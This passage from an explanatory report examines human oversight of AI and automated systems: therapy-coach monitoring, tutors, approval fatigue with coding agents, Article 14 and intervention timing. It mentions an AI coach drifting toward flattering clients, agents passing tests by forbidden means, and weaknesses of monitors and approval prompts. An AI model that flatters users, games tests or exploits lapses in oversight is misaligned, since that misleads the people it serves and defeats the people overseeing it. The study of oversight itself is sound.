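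Small samples also make changes hard to detect. If she reads 100 sessions a week and the fault rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, she will find about two faulty sessions one week and four the next, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Alerts cover every session, so they can catch faults too rare to show up in a sample. A supervisor can also use automatic scores to decide which sessions to read.

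### 350,000 conversations between therapy sessions

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, supervises an AI coach in this way. Clients use the coach between appointments to practise skills and reflect. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight that the company applied to 352,649 conversations over ten months.

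| Layer | What the software does | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Coaches within fixed boundaries | Write the prompts, boundaries and test cases, and try out the coach before launch |
| Live safeguards | Checks each client message for signs of danger | Design the safety rules; the client's own therapist receives alerts and decides whether to restore access after a pause |
| Review | Scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety | Read selected conversations, then change prompts and thresholds |

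The boundaries forbid the coach to diagnose, recommend medication, guide a client through trauma or handle a crisis. The company tests each version in simulated conversations before release. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

In the live layer, a second language model reads each message while the first prepares a reply. If a message raises a mild concern, the coach checks on the client's safety and offers resources. If the client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the therapist, even if no clinician is watching.

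Clinicians review safety events first, and they read low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others. They found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted the threshold.

They also found that when clients described conflicts with other people, the coach increasingly took the client's side instead of helping them consider their own part. The team traced this partly to the coach's memory, because the model took on more of the client's view as the conversation went on. When they gave the model less of the earlier conversation, its scores for avoiding flattery improved.

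An alert for dangerous messages would probably have missed this drift, since each reply could look harmless. The drift might even have improved the measured results. Clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9 per cent of conversations, according to the automatic scoring, and a coach that always agrees could raise that figure.

Grow Therapy's clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in the others. Reading flagged conversations is therefore a good use of their time, but the software could still miss most of the poor ones. For example, if it flagged 100 of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians judged 20 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest to be poor, there would be 20 poor conversations among the flagged ones and 45 among the others. The clinicians therefore also read a random sample of unflagged conversations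 to estimate what the software misses.

Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot usefully review every output, because there are too many and attention fades. Volume alone is a weaker obstacle than they suggest. Reading all of the coach's roughly 35,000 monthly conversations afterwards, at five minutes each, would take about 2,900 hours, or the work of 18 full-time reviewers. That is expensive but possible for a large company. Approving each reply before the client sees it is much less practical, because a client who writes at midnight would have to wait for a clinician.

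The company is also reporting on itself, since three of the five authors work for it, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They don't report how many conversations clinicians read, how often the safety model missed an emergency, or how clients fared under any other arrangement. The account is good evidence that review can uncover faults that remain after careful design, but it can't show how safe the coach is.

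### What an AI tutor can hide from a teacher

A teacher also learns about her class from the questions pupils ask aloud, and she can lose that information when they ask an AI tutor instead. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 157 pupils aged 13 and 14 at a South Korean middle school an AI writing assistant for their English lessons over six weeks. Their teacher used to listen for recurring questions, then stop the class for a short lesson on the difficulty. Once pupils took many of their questions to the assistant, the teacher found it harder to tell which difficulties were common.

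The assistant gave the teacher more time to walk around and check progress. But four or five of the roughly 26 pupils in each observed class took up most of the teacher's attention, and pupils who had rarely asked questions asked even fewer.

The pupils' classwork also became a poor guide to how well they could write English alone, and a teacher who looked only at the classwork would have overestimated the weakest group. In that group, 86.2 per cent of the sentences that pupils built with the assistant were grammatical. But these pupils correctly used only 14 per cent of such sentences in their final written assessment, compared with 65.8 per cent for the strongest group.

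The findings about the teacher's awareness come from one teacher and three observed lessons, with no comparison class. Still, the explanation is simple enough to take seriously. Myung and colleagues recommend a live dashboard that shows teachers the most common errors.

*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool built for university programming courses. After each session, a second AI sorts the student's messages by type, such as planning or debugging, and summarises what the student wanted, where they had trouble and whether they seemed to rely on direct answers. Instructors see the summary but not the transcript, which saves them time and protects the student's privacy.

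Six instructors tried the dashboard with 230 real sessions from a class of 22. On average, they rated its usefulness at 4.5 out of 5 and its trustworthiness at 4. The trustworthiness rating is weak evidence of accuracy, since the instructors had no transcripts to check the summaries against. One asked to be able to inspect the details for students at risk. Another wanted a list of frequent mistakes across the class, which is what the Korean teacher had lost.

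The eight students who took part were mostly comfortable with summaries. One did not want instructors to know how many questions they had asked, and another wanted wrong guesses to stay private. A third warned that students would use the AI less if instructors used the summaries as evidence of plagiarism when grading.

Nobody has yet tested this dashboard in live teaching, and Ma and colleagues accept that its summaries may be wrong. An instructor could check the summaries by comparing some of them with their transcripts, with the students' consent. By the earlier calculation, she would need to compare 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one summary in ten.

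### Effects on the people being watched

When the operator is a person, monitoring can change the work as well as measure it. Most of the research is on employees whose employers record their calls, keystrokes or locations. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 effect sizes from 70 independent samples. On average, monitored employees were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs, and they performed no better.

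In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Invisible Eye?* presents two field studies of electronic monitoring, one of them in two call centres. In the first, employees who were assessed more often had better call quality. Frequent assessment can also bring frequent feedback, which may explain the gain better than the feeling of being watched does.

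Results for employees may not apply to children or patients. They still support telling pupils what the teacher can see and what she will use it for, but they are not a reason to monitor an AI agent less.

### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the problem for chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the "operator" at the control panel, whom this report calls the supervisor. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

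Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and report an occasional double step. People missed more double steps after the first half-hour, however motivated they were. Bainbridge concludes that nobody can watch reliably for rare faults, so an alarm has to detect them. But then someone must notice when the alarm stops working. Making people write down readings doesn't solve this problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

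The supervisor may also be unable to judge what she sees. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people do, a person can't check each decision in real time. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An automated tutor does this if it keeps a struggling pupil's success rate steady by making the exercises easier.

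Later experiments support her account and show when the problem is worst. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated engine system while steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. Participants missed far more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Competing work therefore seems to matter as much as boredom, and a teacher with 30 pupils has a lot of competing work.

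In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with different amounts of automation, and then the automation failed. Those who had used full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do than those who had worked by hand. Participants who had kept part of the decision were less affected. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge had noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, which a supervisor responding to a sudden alert has no time to do.

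She may also have lost the skill she needs. Bainbridge argued that physical skills and knowledge fade without use, so a formerly expert controller who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, and the results were more mixed. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble recognising that an instrument had failed or keeping track of their position without the computer's map.

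In a more recent case from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the study was not a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

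Bainbridge suggests that machines should fail in obvious ways and should stop by themselves where stopping is simple and cheap. She also suggests that people should work by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. The teacher could follow this advice by taking over a different pupil's conversation for ten minutes each day. She would keep her skill at explaining fractions to a confused child and learn how the tutor had been treating him.

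### Approving each action or interrupting

In practice, people stop reading permission requests, so per-action approval does not solve the attention problem even though the software pauses for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement about the company's coding agent, reports that users approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission.

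That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment in the same announcement is stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

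The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code and may have read less carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing approval with an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the decline during a session was large, and it fits the older research on attention.

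Users examined the agent's plans much more closely, rejecting 39 per cent of them. A plan comes up rarely and gives the user a real choice, unlike the fiftieth request to run a test. Users may have rejected some plans more out of taste than because they found an error, and participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* were bad at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

The alternative is to let the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) shows that Claude Code users moved in this direction while approval of each action was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with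 around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent next stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but other explanations would also fit the figures. A user who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, and experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Some of the change may come from users turning off a default they disliked. The figures also come from one company's programming product, and results in programming are easier to test than in law or medicine.

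An interruption doesn't always mean that the user was watching carefully. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase in interruptions as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

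The most important missing number is how many turns needed an interruption. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of turns, users who interrupt 9 per cent of turns might catch every mistake or none. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands didn't test how well people watch an agent work either. But someone who misses a dangerous command when the software stops and asks about it seems unlikely to notice the same command scrolling past.

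Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if regulators followed this advice, but the evidence supports it. The evidence does not support relying only on people's ability to interrupt the AI, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

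These reviews also need to guard against the habit of accepting the AI's suggestions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They could have caught more errors if they had recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

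### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

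The article then lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The teacher's 120 settings would cover little of that list.

| The supervisor must be able to | Would settings alone be enough? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | No, she also has to see how the tutor behaves |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | No, this depends on training and design |
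| Interpret its output correctly | No, she needs access to the output |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output, in any particular situation | Partly, because a new setting affects only later messages |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Only if one setting stops the tutor immediately |

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and refers to oversight during use, so the argument that settings are enough for a system with little risk seems weak. Its basis is that the article allows measures the provider builds in beforehand and asks only for what is proportionate. The courts have not settled the question. The EDPS likewise defines oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. It considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, though it offers this as analysis, not legal interpretation. A later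 EDPS checklist (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

Structured autonomy can still satisfy Article 14 if the supervisor can also see the work and stop it. The article does not require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule.

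These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed that date. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, includes education and employment among the fields with the earlier date. The listed uses in education include evaluating learning outcomes, even if only to steer a pupil's learning, so an AI tutor that adjusts difficulty could well be covered, though an ordinary coding agent usually would not be.

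An AI system also has to be safe to stop. An AI tutor can stop in the middle of an exercise with little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a clinic's records may leave some patients' records in neither the old system nor the new one. The designer has to give that agent points at which it can stop cleanly, or a way to undo what it has begun. When a client is in danger, Grow Therapy's software shows them a crisis line and alerts the therapist rather than simply ending the conversation.

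A person overseeing an AI system needs the authority to stop it as well as the means. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual but, as the EDPS notes, had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A teacher who needs the head's permission to switch off an AI tutor is in a similar position until permission arrives.

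## When supervision becomes micromanagement

A pilot who turns the autopilot's heading knob every second is steering the aircraft, even though each turn only changes a setting. The fractions tutor sends each pupil a message every 75 seconds. If a teacher rewrote its instructions before every message to one pupil, she would likewise, in effect, be choosing the messages. The settings $\theta$ would then change as often as the action $a_t$, and the tutor would have little left to decide.

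A supervisor's use of settings or live control is therefore not enough to show whether she is controlling too much. The line between supervision and micromanagement could instead depend on how often she acts, how much choice she leaves the AI, who has the better information, or whether her actions improve the result.

### Four places to draw the line

The frequency of intervention is the easiest sign of micromanagement to measure, but it is unreliable. A physical therapist who adjusts the force on a patient's leg within every step intervenes constantly, yet Hasson and colleagues argue that patients may benefit. A teacher who intervenes once in a lesson can still do harm if she supplies the common denominator just as the pupil is about to find it.

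The amount of choice left to the operator is no more reliable as a sign of micromanagement. The agent that carries out Holland's plans has almost no choices, which is sensible if a cheap model would choose badly. In the delegation model, the teacher did better by capping the tutor's help than by giving the tutor full freedom. A manager can also restrict a programmer only on the component the programmer knows best, and that restriction may do more damage than a dozen others.

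Supervisors have a stronger reason to control more when their information is better, and a strong reason to control less when it is poor. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) simulates a swarm of robots that searches an area for the best site, much as honeybees choose a nest. A supervisor can attract the robots by placing beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts only robots already exploring nearby, while a strong one also sends out robots waiting at the base.

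With strong beacons, a stubborn supervisor could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. With weak beacons, the swarm more often chose the best site despite her. In another simulation, the supervisor knew where the best site was but did not know that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at least 80 per cent of its robots with strong beacons and at most 21 per cent with weak ones.

The strong beacon would help a supervisor who was right, because the swarm often fails to choose the best site on its own. In one set of simulations without a supervisor, 50 robots chose the best of six sites 65 per cent of the time, but the best of 48 sites only 39 per cent. The designer has to set the beacon's strength without knowing how well informed the supervisor will be.

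The person with better information may be too slow or too busy to use it. The law lets a captain break rules in an emergency partly because she is on board, but also because there may be no time to ask anyone else. Who should decide therefore depends partly on who has better information, and also on who can act in time and has attention to spare.

The best way to distinguish micromanagement from useful supervision is by its effect on the result. A supervisor micromanages when she controls choices that would turn out as well or better if she left them to the operator. Choices that would turn out equally well count because controlling them takes up her time, even when it does no harm. If the operator is a pupil or a patient, the result must also include what they learn by acting for themselves.

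When a supervisor overrides an operator, nobody sees how the operator's choice would have turned out. The supervisor can get some evidence by holding back at random when a mistake would do little harm. Suppose the teacher wants to correct the tutor's style on 40 minor occasions and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to step in. If pupils solve the next exercise on 14 of the 20 occasions when she steps in and on 15 of the 20 when she doesn't, her corrections are probably not worth much of her time, though 20 cases of each are too few to rule out a modest benefit. She should never leave the decision to chance when a message is about self-harm.

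### How long to wait between interventions

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the right frequency depends on the work. Suppose each intervention costs $k$, in units such as seconds of lesson time. Between interventions the work drifts away from what the supervisor wants, and $t$ minutes after the last one it does harm at a rate of $at$ per minute. If she intervenes every $T$ minutes, the harm adds up to $aT^2/2$ in each interval. The average cost per minute is then

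$$C(T) = \frac{k}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

Longer intervals reduce the cost of intervening and increase the harm from drift. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{a}}$$

With $k = 8$ and $a = 0.25$, the best interval is 8 minutes.

| Interval in minutes | Cost of intervening, per minute | Harm from drift, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
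| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

A supervisor who intervenes every 2 minutes does as badly as one who waits 32 minutes. Halving or doubling the best interval, however, raises the cost by only a quarter. If the drift were 16 times as fast ($a = 4$), the best interval would be 2 minutes, so intervening that often can be micromanagement with one operator and good supervision with another.

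Research on robots supports the idea that more capable operators need less frequent attention. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes experiments by Michael Goodrich and colleagues, who tested four control systems on a robot and varied how long its user neglected it. The more autonomy the robot had, the less its performance suffered from neglect. In the model, greater autonomy corresponds to a smaller $a$ and a longer interval. A supervisor who keeps the same interval after her operator improves may therefore begin to micromanage.

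The model assumes that each intervention corrects the work immediately. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* separates two measures that the model combines: how a robot's performance falls while its user neglects it, and how it rises once the user starts interacting with it again. If recovery is slow, an intervention takes longer than giving the instruction.

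The interval model doesn't work when the harm is sudden and irreversible. Suppose an agent starts to delete a clinic's records and the supervisor has 30 seconds to stop it. If she checks every 8 minutes, she has about a 6 per cent chance of looking in time. To be sure of catching it, she would have to check every 30 seconds, and checking alone would take 16 units per minute, eight times the minimum in the table. She should prevent the deletion with a limit or require approval for it, and use the interval model only for harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired.

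### Replanning every 30 seconds

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the effect of frequent intervention in a simulation where one person supervised several unmanned vehicles. The vehicles searched an area, followed targets and destroyed hostile ones. Planning software proposed new task lists, which the person could accept, reject or change. Between decisions, the vehicles kept to the last approved plan and could exchange tasks.

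*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) compared the effects of software prompting people to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised workload and lowered the performance of the whole system. People who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own also increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

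*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a second experiment, in which people could set the interval between prompts themselves. Each of the 29 participants supervised three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could turn a dial to any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off.

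People found and tracked targets worst in missions that began at 30 seconds, and destroyed the largest number of hostile targets in those that began at 45 seconds. The dial seemed to help people control their workload, which no longer differed between the three conditions, but Clare and colleagues found no overall improvement in performance from providing it.

The intervals people chose also depended on the interval they started with. The median average interval was 30 seconds in missions that began at 30, and 45 seconds in those that began at 45. In missions that began at 120 seconds, 21 of the 29 people changed the interval, and on average they shortened it. Clare and colleagues suggest that they may have been bored. A bored supervisor is likely to intervene because she has nothing else to do, whether or not the operator needs her.

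The experiment does not show exactly why the 30-second start did harm. People opened the planning tool about equally often in all three conditions, and the average interval they chose was not clearly related to performance. One explanation is that the prompts interrupted people's other work, even when they did not act on the prompts. If so, a dashboard that constantly prompts a teacher to adjust her tutors could distract her even before she changes a setting.

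The best rate of replanning also depends on the goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. A rate that one commander would want might seem excessive to another who cares mostly about tracking.

### Commands that arrive too early

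Waiting can help when a person supervises a swarm of robots, because each command disturbs the group and the robots need time to settle. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence. It does not occur in the interval model, where waiting always does some harm.

Suppose a supervisor tells three robots standing in a row to head north. Their compasses are imperfect, so one outer robot heads 30 degrees east of north, the other heads 30 degrees west of north, and the middle one heads due north. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. The outer robots' errors fall to 15 degrees, then 7.5, and after eight seconds they are below 2 degrees. But if the supervisor sends a new command every two seconds, the robots start again each time with new errors and never agree on a direction.

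*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 21 people that used the same averaging rule. Each person guided 40 simulated robots around a 100 by 100 metre field containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together was important. In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the display was 10 seconds out of date. Another condition had the same delay, but the display predicted where each robot would be.

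| Condition | Commands | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity, which measures how hard it is to split the group, was higher when the delay made people wait to see what their last command had done. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

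The evidence is weaker for the number of targets found, which mattered most to the mission. People with the delay kept the swarm together better but found fewer targets, unless they also had the predictions. Those who had them found nearly as many targets as people without a delay and gave about a third fewer commands. This suggests that many of the extra commands achieved little, but a study of 21 people could have missed a real difference of one or two targets.

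The effect itself has firmer support from mathematics. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the distance from the goal or follows a similar rule. The paper also gave a method for calculating the best time to issue a command.

This can happen even with a single robot. Suppose a robot covers a tenth of its remaining distance every second and is heading for a point 10 metres away, but the supervisor now wants it to stop after 1 metre. If she tells it immediately, it slows down as it approaches the new goal and takes 29 seconds to get within 5 centimetres. If she waits one second, the robot covers that metre on its way to the old goal, and she can give it the new goal when it is already there. This works only because the old goal lies beyond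 the new one. If the new goal were behind the robot, waiting would waste time.

People can learn some of this timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to approximate the best moment to redirect a robot swarm from one formation to another. They did better when the display made it easier to see how close the robots were to agreement.

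A similar problem could arise with a coding agent, though these experiments did not test one. An agent that moves a function from one file to another may temporarily break the program. A supervisor who sees the failed tests and sends a correction could disrupt a change the agent was about to complete. She can avoid this by judging the work only when the agent reports that a step is finished, and by setting limits on anything she could not repair afterwards.

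### Intervening only when every goal would benefit

An AI assistant that helps a person steer has the supervisor's problem in reverse, because it may be more skilled than the person but doesn't know where she wants to go. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), McMahan, Peng and colleagues let the assistant replace the person's action only when its own is expected to be better for every goal she might have. Their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance, uses a diffusion model to propose the assistant's actions.

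Let $a_p$ be the action of the person (the pilot), $a_c$ the assistant's (the copilot's), and $G$ the set of possible goals. The software estimates $Q(s, a \mid g)$, the total reward to expect in situation $s$ if someone takes action $a$ now, an expert acts from then on, and the goal is $g$. When the number of goals is finite, the assistant's advantage is

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q(s, a_c \mid g) - Q(s, a_p \mid g)\big)$$

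Each goal counts as +1 if the assistant's action is better for it and −1 if the person's is. The assistant acts only when $A = 1$, which requires its action to be better for every goal.

McMahan and colleagues tested the rule in a game where people land a rocket at one of nine places. Suppose the rocket drifts left and the assistant would push it right. If the push is better for the six landing places on the right and worse for the three on the left, $A = (6 - 3)/9 = 1/3$, and the person keeps control. If the rocket is about to flip over, firing a side thruster is better wherever the person wants to land, so $A = 1$ and the assistant fires it.

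Eight people played the game alone, with an assistant that adjusted every action, and with the new rule.

| Control | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant assistance | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Assistance under the rule | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constant assistant prevented most crashes but often kept people from landing where they wanted, or from landing at all. The rule removed nearly all of these failures but led to more than twice as many crashes. Constant assistance is still the better choice for someone who cares only about avoiding crashes. Otherwise, this is some of the clearest evidence that the same assistant can do better by acting less.

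McMahan and colleagues also prove two guarantees. If the person is nearly perfect, the expected result with the rule is at least as good as her own, and if she is very poor, it is at least as good as the assistant's. The theorem doesn't cover people between these extremes, and it depends on accurate estimates of $Q$. They got their estimates by training an expert in the simulated game, where a program could score every landing, but nobody has a program that can score a conversation about fractions this way.

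The rule also depends on which goals the designer includes. If the designer of a homework tutor included "finish without thinking" among a pupil's possible goals, giving the pupil the full answer would always be best for at least one goal, so the rule would never prevent it. The sign function makes this worse because even a slight advantage for one goal can block a correction that matters greatly for the others.

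A teacher is in a better position than this assistant because she sets the goal. She needs to compare the two actions only for that goal $g$, and she can include the cost of stepping in. She should intervene when

$$Q(s, a_{\text{teacher}} \mid g) - Q(s, a_{\text{tutor}} \mid g) > k$$

with all three quantities in the same units. She can't calculate this, but she can ask roughly the same question. If the tutor states a false rule for adding fractions, correcting it is worth her time. If it draws a pie where she would have drawn a number line, it usually isn't. The stricter rule suits supervisors who can't see what a skilled operator is trying to do, such as a manager who looks over an engineer's shoulder for a minute.

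### Structure and the operator's motivation

People in the rocket game felt their inputs affected the flight about as much under the rule as when they flew alone, and much more than with constant assistance. This matters because people who have no say in their work may stop trying. A supervisor might conclude that she has to choose between giving clear instructions and keeping people motivated.

Research in schools suggests that structure and autonomy can go together. In 2010, Hyungshim Jang, Johnmarshall Reeve and Edward Deci published a study of 133 American high-school classrooms. Observers rated how much structure each teacher provided, such as clear expectations and useful feedback, and how much the teacher supported autonomy, for example by giving reasons, taking pupils' views seriously and avoiding pressure. Teachers who did more of one tended to do more of the other, and both were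 associated with more engaged behaviour in class. When 1,584 pupils described their own engagement, only support for autonomy independently predicted it.

The study was correlational, so engaged classes may also have made it easier for teachers to be supportive. It measured engagement, and pupils can be engaged without learning much. But it is good evidence that the two can go together, since many teachers managed both.

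The supervisor of a human operator therefore doesn't need to make her goals vague to avoid micromanaging. She can set a demanding goal and firm limits, explain the reasons for them, and let the operator choose the method. She also has to count lost motivation as part of the harm done by each correction. If that raised $k$ in the earlier example from 8 to 18, the best interval would grow from 8 to 12 minutes.

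None of this is evidence about AI agents, because the benefit in the classroom depends on how pupils feel about their work and how hard they choose to try. Correcting an agent too often takes up the supervisor's time and disrupts the agent's work, and researchers have to measure those effects separately. An agent may also need closer control than a person would accept, for example because it is more likely to pass a test by forbidden means.

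The classroom findings do apply to the people an AI system works with. A teacher can tell the fractions tutor to explain why an exercise matters and to let the pupil choose between two exercises of equal difficulty. Those instructions support the pupil's autonomy but leave the tutor with less choice.

### When repeated interventions should become a setting

Even with the right interval and the right moment, a supervisor has a problem if she keeps correcting the same thing. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how a system should let people step in temporarily and how they should use what they learn from it. Herrmann calls a lasting change of settings a reconfiguration.

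People who share a system need to know whether a change is an intervention, which applies once, or a reconfiguration, which applies from then on. Someone who turns a knob on an office coffee machine to get more water in one cup has intervened, and the next person still gets the usual amount. If the knob changed every later cup as well, turning it would be a reconfiguration, and colleagues would get weak coffee without knowing why. If almost everyone adds water, the office should change the standard amount.

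Herrmann applies this to the brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. If a button suspended the assistant for a short, fixed time instead, drivers would not have to remember. If drivers press it at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer could use map data to suspend the assistant there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab.

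This requires the system to record when people intervene, and preferably why. The software might then suggest a new setting, the user might make a small change herself, or she might ask a specialist to do it. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision, because a new setting affects everyone who uses the system. Grow Therapy did something similar when it adjusted its safety model's threshold after clinicians' reviews.

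Herrmann bases the account on analysis and examples, and says that no complete interface of this kind exists to test. The account also doesn't specify how many interventions are too many. A supervisor can estimate a limit by comparing the time spent intervening with the time needed to create a rule. Suppose the teacher steps in twice a lesson, for three minutes each time, because the tutor converts fractions to decimals. If she needs 30 minutes to write and test a rule against this, she will recover that time after five lessons, provided the tutor follows the rule.

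Turning a frequent intervention into a setting can still be a mistake. If drivers are right to suspend the brake assistant at only half of the entrances, a setting that suspends it at every entrance would remove protection where they need it. The teacher's rule would also get in the way when a pupil has to compare 3/8 with 0.4. A narrower rule, such as one limited to exercises on adding fractions, would avoid this.

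The supervisor's own judgement may also be the problem. The teacher who trained the SPARC robot admitted in her diary that she tended to stop even good suggestions. A designer who saw only her cancellations might have changed the robot's behaviour to match. Before turning a repeated correction into a permanent setting, a supervisor should leave some of the lower-stakes cases alone and see how they turn out. If the operator does just as well without her, she should step in less often.
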